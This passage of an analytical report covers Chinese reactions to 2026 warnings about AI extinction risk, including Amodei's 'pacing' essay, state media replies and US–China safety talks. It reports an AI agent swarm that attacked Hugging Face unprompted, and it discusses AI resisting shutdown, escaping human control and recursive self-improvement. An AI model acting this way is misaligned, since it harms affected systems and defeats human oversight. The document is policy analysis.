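Liang Fang, who leads AI safety work at Concordia AI in Beijing, gave the New York Times a cultural explanation. She said that in Western stories such as *Frankenstein*, people create life and it turns on them, while Chinese culture stresses the unity of heaven and humanity (天人合一) and regards people as part of nature. In this view, AI also comes from nature, so people see technology as a companion and do not expect it to bring destruction.

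Her explanation can be turned into an argument against the warnings. If Westerners expect machines to rebel because they grew up with stories about rebellious creatures, their expectation is not evidence about machines. People who grew up with other stories would start by expecting coexistence and would ask for evidence before changing their minds. The astrophysicist Zhang Shuangnan took this attitude at a Beijing forum in March 2026, saying that people are evolving together with AI and that it makes life better.

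The weakness of this objection is that Bostrom's reasoning doesn't depend on AI rebelling. His grass-counting machine does what someone built it to do. AI could also be part of nature and still be dangerous, as viruses and earthquakes are. Nor does the origin of a fear determine whether it is justified. Someone who learned to fear snakes from the Bible could still be right that a snake in their garden is dangerous.

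The Chinese authors who did warn are a more direct test. Jiang Xiaoyuan described AI as a tiger cub, and Zhao Tingyang wanted a bomb inside the machine. Another is Gao Wen, whose paper and lectures the Carnegie Endowment considers an early sign that some of China's most influential scientists were thinking about catastrophe. At the March forum, Zhang shared the stage with Liu Cixin, China's best-known science-fiction writer. Liu said that once AI makes most decisions, it will be meaningless to ask whether humans are advancing or declining, because civilisation will no longer be mainly theirs. This is not a forecast of extinction, but it is far from companionship. 世界新聞網's *360集團周鴻禕：未來全球將誕生百億個「龍蝦」智能體* ("Zhou Hongyi of 360: the world will have ten billion 'lobster' agents") reports both men's remarks.

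A few famous exceptions don't refute a claim about what most people in a culture find natural. Liang may well be right that *Frankenstein* means little to many Chinese engineers. But nobody has shown that people who believe in the unity of heaven and humanity worry less about AI than those who don't. The students at Tsinghua and Peking University also gave AI the same rank among causes of extinction as American adults did.

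### Fear as a sales pitch

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, mocked the American laboratories in October. In 钛媒体's *周鸿祎谈AI* ("Zhou Hongyi on AI"), he joked that a company would be embarrassed to claim AGI unless it could say its model had got out of control or hacked something. He also accused the industry of calling for a slowdown while speeding up.

While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the American site TechCrunch, argued that a company that calls its product a threat to humanity is also telling investors that it is ahead. Her reasoning was that a model must be capable to be dangerous, since nobody fears that a weak one will escape. She suspected that a more dangerous model might even raise a company's valuation. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) ("AI companies keep warning of doomsday: real worry or showing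 off?") relayed her argument to Chinese readers.

Other writers see the warnings as a bid for power. Zhou Zhou's *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (2026) describes the debate as a contest over who gets to define "danger" and write the industry's rules, with the public absent. Dong Ting made a milder argument in 2025 about competing definitions of AI risk. She wrote that nuclear weapons have a measurable blast and fallout, but AI is "a blank canvas". She cites OpenAI's emphasis on alignment as an example of a company choosing a risk that suits its own skills, though she grants that it also reflects a real technical problem. Minval found a more hostile view common in Chinese technology circles and media, where the warnings are said to be meant to slow down Asian competitors.

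Much of this scepticism reached Chinese readers from abroad, through the same channels as the warnings. A month before Zhou Hongyi's joke, 凤凰网's *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026) ("Anthropic's big scandal dug up") presented the research of an American blogger, Kevin Bass, who claims that the same circle of people raises the alarm and then receives the budgets and authority to deal with it. In Fortune, Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) argued to American readers that the warnings serve as marketing.

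The article on Bass adds its own resigned argument against being anxious. If the warnings are true, AI will replace everyone, and if they are hype, the bubble will burst and the jobs will be lost anyway. But if the warnings are true, what happens depends on whether anyone acts, which is a good reason to find out.

The marketing theory fits poorly with the case of Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September alarm. He left about two months before he would have received his shares, and said that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026) ("Anthropic researcher's resignation floods the internet") reported this detail, so Chinese readers didn't hear only from the cynics. Yoshua Bengio argued more broadly, according to 聯合新聞網, that slowing down is against the interests of companies that are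 about to go public, perhaps at valuations in the trillions of dollars. Korosec, too, thought many of the people giving warnings were sincerely worried.

A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. Zhou Hongyi is the clearest example. In the same interview, he said that loss of control was certain and unavoidable, and that AI would not need to become conscious to betray people. He sells security products, so fear is good for his business too. Readers who discount Amodei's warnings for that reason would have to discount Zhou's as well, which leaves them to judge the argument itself.

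A better objection is that nobody can check the numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, replied that such claims can be neither proved nor disproved and so are unscientific. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), calls them "prophecies". The same objection applies to a confident forecast that nothing will happen. Vermeer and his colleagues studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. They found big obstacles to each but wrote that the threat "cannot be ruled out".

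### Zeng Yi and Xue Lan in Washington

Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, two of the most prominent Chinese experts, accepted the warning in public. On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion of existential risk at the US Capitol. Max Tegmark and David Krueger attended in person, and Zeng and Xue joined by video from China. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, criticised Sanders for including the Chinese scientists.

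Sanders asked whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Zeng sided with those giving the warning. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he said that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a statement calling for a halt to superintelligence, because there was no scientific evidence that anyone could keep it safe. He added that catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence, because people who believe that today's systems truly understand them may trust those systems with decisions they can't handle.

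Zeng's account of how control fails is also a reply to the argument about cutting the power. He said control depends first on whether people hand decisions to AI, and then on whether they can tell when and how to step in. He thought that judging when and how to step in was getting harder because the systems work too fast for people to spot the danger.

Some of Zeng's other arguments are weaker. He cited the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing to suggest that a provably safe AI may be impossible. Turing showed that no single procedure can correctly predict, for every possible program, whether it will stop. But it is still possible to prove things about a particular program, and engineers routinely do so for small ones. Zeng also said that his institute had sorted AI threats into 94 classes and found a counterpart for each in human behaviour, so AI is a "mirror" of its training data.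 But Bostrom's grass-counting machine would resist being switched off without having learned malice from anyone.

Zeng is also a difficult case for the view that Chinese philosophy makes people calm. He drew on Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty Confucian who taught that knowing and acting are one, to argue that people who know AI is dangerous must do something about it. He has warned that a superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants. Yet, drawing on the same tradition, he told Krueger that he pictured the future very differently, as a society in which people, animals and a "super altruistic" AI live together.

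Xue spoke mostly about institutions. He called international efforts "not enough and not very effective", and blamed uncertainty about the risks, technology that moves faster than regulation, and geopolitics. He rejected the idea of an AI race between China and the United States, and proposed that the two countries work together on safety standards and emergency protocols. His own institute, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, then published his answers in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), which opens with a line about "potential existential AI risks". A leading Chinese university was therefore willing to publish on the subject, at least in English.

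### Do the experts really agree?

Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, told Reuters in September that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over how those risks "are framed and prioritised". The Sanders panel supports his claim. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong 2026) also supports it. Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, wants the two governments to keep a joint list of warning signs, such as power-seeking by AI agents.

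Tse was speaking of experts, but officials can have different priorities. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that he put threats to social stability first, including deepfakes and influence operations, then cyberattacks, and did not mention human extinction.

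The word "prioritised" also obscures disagreement about what is likely to happen. Two people who both think AI could escape control may rank the danger differently because only one expects it soon. The think tank CAICT ranked loss of control "medium-low" because it thought the danger was not near, whereas Hubinger thinks there is more than one chance in ten that AI will kill everyone within a decade. Changing the framing would not remove this disagreement.

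## The dispute over American calls to slow down, September to December 2026

On 10 September 2026 Guangming Online, a Chinese state news site, carried a Global Times report headlined with a US researcher's "doomsday warning" that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity. Global Times had taken the story from Axios, which reported two days earlier that three researchers at Anthropic feared this could happen within the decade. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the opening of the Global Times report, which presents the warning as ordinary foreign news, notes that the researchers did not call the threat imminent, and does not question their motives.

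Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had set off the alarm, claimed in a post on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity by 2030. He added that this was not a marketing stunt. The post drew more than 150 million views, according to NDTV's *Like Hitler Getting Nuclear Bomb*.

On 12 September, Coxon's former boss, Dario Amodei, published an essay in which he took up the warnings and tied them to a policy on China. Global Times attacked him in an editorial the next day.

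### What Amodei wrote about China

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development by helping to build the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared what a more capable swarm might do if it were just as poorly aligned.

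He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it. He did not ask companies to stop training models. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

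His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so that they could check its practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of this last step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

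The quarrel was mainly over what Anthropic's CEO wrote about China. He saw "grave danger" for America and every other country if China took the lead in AI, and he wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wanted America to refuse to sell China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling, and prevent unauthorised "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. If the measures worked, he expected them to "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes that sentence, which is the best evidence for the newspaper's claim that the proposals serve commercial interests.

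Amodei also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". He saw no contradiction, because a country that slows down alone may be overtaken by one that doesn't. He told CBS News that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. Anthropic's answer, in a 2026 post describing two scenarios for 2028, was that America was most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it had first defended its advantage in computing power. A Chinese official would take this as an invitation to negotiate after China had lost.

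Some outsiders who accepted the danger disliked the approach. Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser, wrote to a Singapore newspaper that China could hardly be expected to join talks after Amodei had called it "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci conceded that the export controls might be sound but objected to opening an appeal for partnership with them.

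### The charge of containment

In its editorial of 13 September, the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper argued that Amodei's true aim was to curb China's AI development, preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from global AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

China Daily followed with an editorial on 14 September, after Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed Amodei. It called their agreement a "coordinated play". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily said they wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. China Daily also argued that American restrictions had failed, citing the success of DeepSeek and Kimi K3, but if so, it is less clear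 why more restrictions would be such a threat.

On the same day, a journalist asked the foreign ministry about the essay. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

Amodei's essay also repeated a demand that Beijing was already disputing. A few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, including Anthropic's Claude. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies used distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

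Global Times quoted experts who saw a commercial motive. Xiao Qian, vice dean of the Tsinghua institute that had published Xue Lan's remarks on existential risk, said that cheap, open Chinese models were challenging Anthropic's closed ones, so Amodei wanted to protect his company. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who had once worked with Amodei, said that an AI company gains when people believe its product will decide the future of civilisation, because governments then treat the company as "strategic infrastructure", its valuation rises, and new competitors find it harder to enter the market.

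Global Times was right that Amodei wanted to hold China back, because he said so. The evidence is weaker for the further claim that safety was only his pretext. His plan would slow his own company and its American rivals, and he had committed Anthropic to the first step before anyone else agreed. Donald Trump also attacked the calls for a slowdown on 14 September, calling them part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, almost the opposite of what Beijing's newspapers were alleging.

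The editorial also exaggerated when it claimed that Amodei wanted to exclude China from global governance. China had no part in his second step but was the main partner in the third.

Western writers made the same charge. The Decoder, a Western technology site, had already compared an Amodei essay to a "Cold War playbook" in a June headline. In the United States, Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War after he told CBS that he had "a hawkish position on China". Global Times cited doubts that the BBC had reported. Chinese critics could take much of their material from English-language sources, as they could for the theory that fear is a sales pitch.

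Both newspapers accepted that AI might be dangerous. Global Times warned that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". China Daily wrote that the two countries "should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone", and looked forward to their planned talks on AI safety. China Daily is written for foreigners, and Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping on 24 September, so its editorial is better evidence of what Beijing wanted Americans to hear than of what Chinese readers thought.

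### What Beijing published on the same risks

Chen Yixin's article on AI appeared that weekend in China Cyberspace, a magazine of the internet regulator. ChinaTalk dates it to 12 September and The Straits Times to the 13th. Either way, Chen was almost certainly not responding to Amodei, whose essay came out on Saturday in the United States. A minister of state security would need more than a day to write a long article and get it approved.

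Chen nevertheless made a similar accusation. He wrote that "certain countries" were exploiting their lead in theory, models and computing power, and that they were blacklisting foreign companies, controlling exports, monopolising technical standards and building closed systems in the name of national security. According to the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia, he also warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure.

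Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk finds that Chen puts the Party's political security at the centre of the article and judges every threat to the economy or society by what it means for the Party. He hopes for practical benefits, including better schools, hospitals, transport and care for the elderly. Zhang concludes that Beijing won't hold back a useful technology because another country "fears hypotheticals". Chen doesn't list extinction among the dangers, but his job is to deal with spies, sabotage and unrest, so the omission is weak evidence about what other officials believe.

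Standards officials took a position closer to Amodei's on 14 September, when they released the third version of the AI safety governance framework. It says AI shows a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement" and calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology may move beyond human control. Amodei had cited the same process two days earlier, as The Straits Times noted in *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*.

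Recursive self-improvement could cause the sudden leaps in intelligence that the 2025 version had left unexplained, as it does in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Amodei's essay cannot have been the source, because two days is too short a time to draft and approve a national framework. The drafters could have found the idea in Bostrom, in the American companies' earlier publications or in the work of Chinese scientists. They also drew a milder conclusion than Amodei, who wrote that such self-improvement should go ahead "very carefully, if at all".

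Shares in Shenzhen Sinovatio, a Chinese cybersecurity company, rose by as much as 10% on the morning of 15 September, their fourth trading day of gains. The rally would therefore have begun on 10 September, when the Anthropic researchers' warnings appeared in the Chinese press. The warnings may not have caused it, and investors can buy cybersecurity shares without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

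Beijing and Amodei also disagree about method. China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies. It has also begun to draft a compulsory safety standard for AI agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters would be the world's first. Such a standard could restrain companies more firmly than a voluntary promise, but it would apply after they had built the capability, whereas Amodei wanted to slow development itself.

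### Liu Shengyu's blog post

The most popular Chinese reply came from Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer who expects AI to match him at his job within a year. He posted it on his WeChat blog after DeepSeek released its V4.1-Flash model. ChinaTalk dates the post to 13 September, while the South Korean site iNews24 dates it to 14 September and reports more than 100,000 views in two days.

Liu fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves. A tiny minority would then rise to something close to "machine ascension", while everyone else made do with weak systems. He trusts neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to share their technology, and he trusts Anthropic least. He wrote that, to put it dramatically, Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies". He stays at DeepSeek because it gives its models away.

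Zhang calls Liu's comparison with the bomb abhorrent, but thinks Liu probably saw it as a fair answer to what Amodei says about China. Liu and Amodei both think the other's side would abuse the most advanced AI, and both keep building it because rivals would carry on without them. The comparison makes sense only if AI will be enormously powerful, so Liu accepts that half of the extinction argument, though he worries more about who owns AI than about AI itself.

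The business and technology sites Huxiu and 36Kr covered the post sympathetically, as did the state-owned financial outlet Yicai. DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked Liu to take it down. According to Zhang, comments on Zhihu, on the social platform Xiaohongshu and under the post itself were overwhelmingly supportive. People praised DeepSeek's "inclusive vision" and called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human". One complaint, that Amodei's talk of major risks was alarmist and stale, went further than Liu had.

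These comments come without counts, and Zhang chose which ones to quote. Liu could also choose which comments appeared under his own post. On 15 September he wrote that he had not written the piece to attack Anthropic. Readers had picked out the passage about Hitler from a long and rather sad reflection on losing a craft to a machine.

### Does distrust of the speaker explain the reaction?

Zhang thinks the main obstacle to understanding is that many Chinese readers can't believe Amodei means what he says. She describes explaining his views to a Chinese acquaintance during a machine-learning conference in Seoul in the summer. Amodei believes that AI will multiply national power and that democracy is better than dictatorship, so he concludes that democracies must stay ahead and should therefore restrict exports to China. The acquaintance, who reads machine-learning papers and works closely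 with researchers, was baffled and asked whether it was really that straightforward, with nothing else behind it.

According to Zhang, political analysts in Beijing find Americans' stated reasons too simple, so they study balance sheets and opinion polls for other motives and expect to find a coordinated plot against China. She traces this habit to the Maoist decades. Chinese engineers, by contrast, thought until recently that they shared their American colleagues' hopes for technology, and they are angry to find that some of those colleagues see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. On this account, they now see a warning from Anthropic about extinction as one more move against China.

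The physicist Yao Shunyu had earlier left Anthropic for Google DeepMind after less than a year, citing the company's description of China as an "adversarial nation" as a key reason, according to the newsletter asiabits. He had worked with the people whose sincerity is in question, so he knew them well when he objected to their politics.

Amodei's January essay is harder to reconcile with Zhang's argument. It also opposed chip sales to China and attacked the Communist Party by name, yet most Chinese outlets summarised it calmly. If Amodei's name alone discredited a warning, the January essay should have met the same anger.

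One answer is that Chinese readers in January had not seen the worst of what he wrote about China, because Chinese versions had mostly left it out. In September the state newspapers led with his sentences on China. Readers may have distrusted him more because they now knew what he thought of their government. This explanation preserves part of Zhang's argument, but it also suggests that readers were reacting more to his policy than to who he was.

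The Global Times report of 10 September supports the same conclusion. The Global Times attacked Amodei three days later, but it passed on this warning about the same company and the same danger without complaint. Nobody in the report asked for export controls. The comparison isn't perfect, because a researcher who resigns in protest is easier to like than a chief executive preparing to sell shares.

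Amodei was also now proposing a policy, with the support of his biggest competitors and less than two weeks before a summit. This gave officials a reason to reply, which his general essay in January had not. The two sets of reactions also come from different people. Duff had counted mostly commercial outlets, and nobody has published a similar count for September, so AI Era and Synced may have summarised the new essay as calmly as the old one.

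### Can America slow down without China?

A columnist in The New Indian Express gave a reason why it matters whether Chinese leaders believe the warning, drawing on a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models two countries racing for advanced AI. In one of its four cases, Subversion, the leading country pauses and the other sprints to overtake it. The columnist thinks Amodei assumes this case and wants export controls to stop the sprint.

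Some made-up numbers show how the country that is behind might decide. Racing gives it an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing control of its AI, while joining the pause gives it a certain gain of 4. If its leaders count losing control as a loss of 10, their expected gain from racing is 6, so they race. If they count it as a loss of 30, the expected gain falls to 2, so they join the pause.

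Taking away the country's chips might also discourage it, by making the prize harder to win. But the columnist reports that in the preprint's model, Subversion ends when the country behind sees a catastrophe as worse, not when its chip supply falls. If the model is right, persuading Chinese leaders that AI could escape control would help Amodei's plan more than export controls would, and insulting them makes that harder. The columnist notes that the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

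Each government would also need to check that the other was keeping its word. Amodei compared his proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between Washington and Moscow. Satellites could count missiles, but from outside, a data centre where AI is building its successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies might see the difference, but Chinese companies would need to have them too.

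The two governments still agreed to keep talking, and at the September summit they arranged a channel for reporting AI incidents. Axios reported on 25 September that Washington had also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. On 26 September China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune, although Beijing also said that it valued Washington's use of the term. Chinese officials had spent the month rejecting American alarm about AI, but they accepted talks that Washington had named after the technology's most alarming form. It is not clear what the talks had achieved by the end of the year.

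In November, Amodei welcomed the incident channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but wrote mainly about American law. He proposed five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Despite Chinese criticism, he still wanted to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls", and argued that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

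ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an American analysis published in December, questions whether a slowdown would endanger the American lead. It puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind the American ones, and estimates that the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months if the Chinese laboratories couldn't learn from the American ones. The article compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. Their ways of learning from the American laboratories include distillation, copying methods that those laboratories have already proved, and reading what they publish.

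When the leader slows down, the follower loses some of that help. If American companies held each new model back for six months of extra testing, Chinese companies would wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI to automate research would reduce America's lead more, though probably not eliminate it. The article concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies.

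If this is correct, Amodei's slowdown could go ahead without the new curbs that angered Beijing. America might still need the existing ones, because the article's argument that the lead would survive rests partly on China's shortage of chips. A Chinese reader who already suspected that "pacing" was about staying ahead would also notice how much of the article is about preserving that lead.
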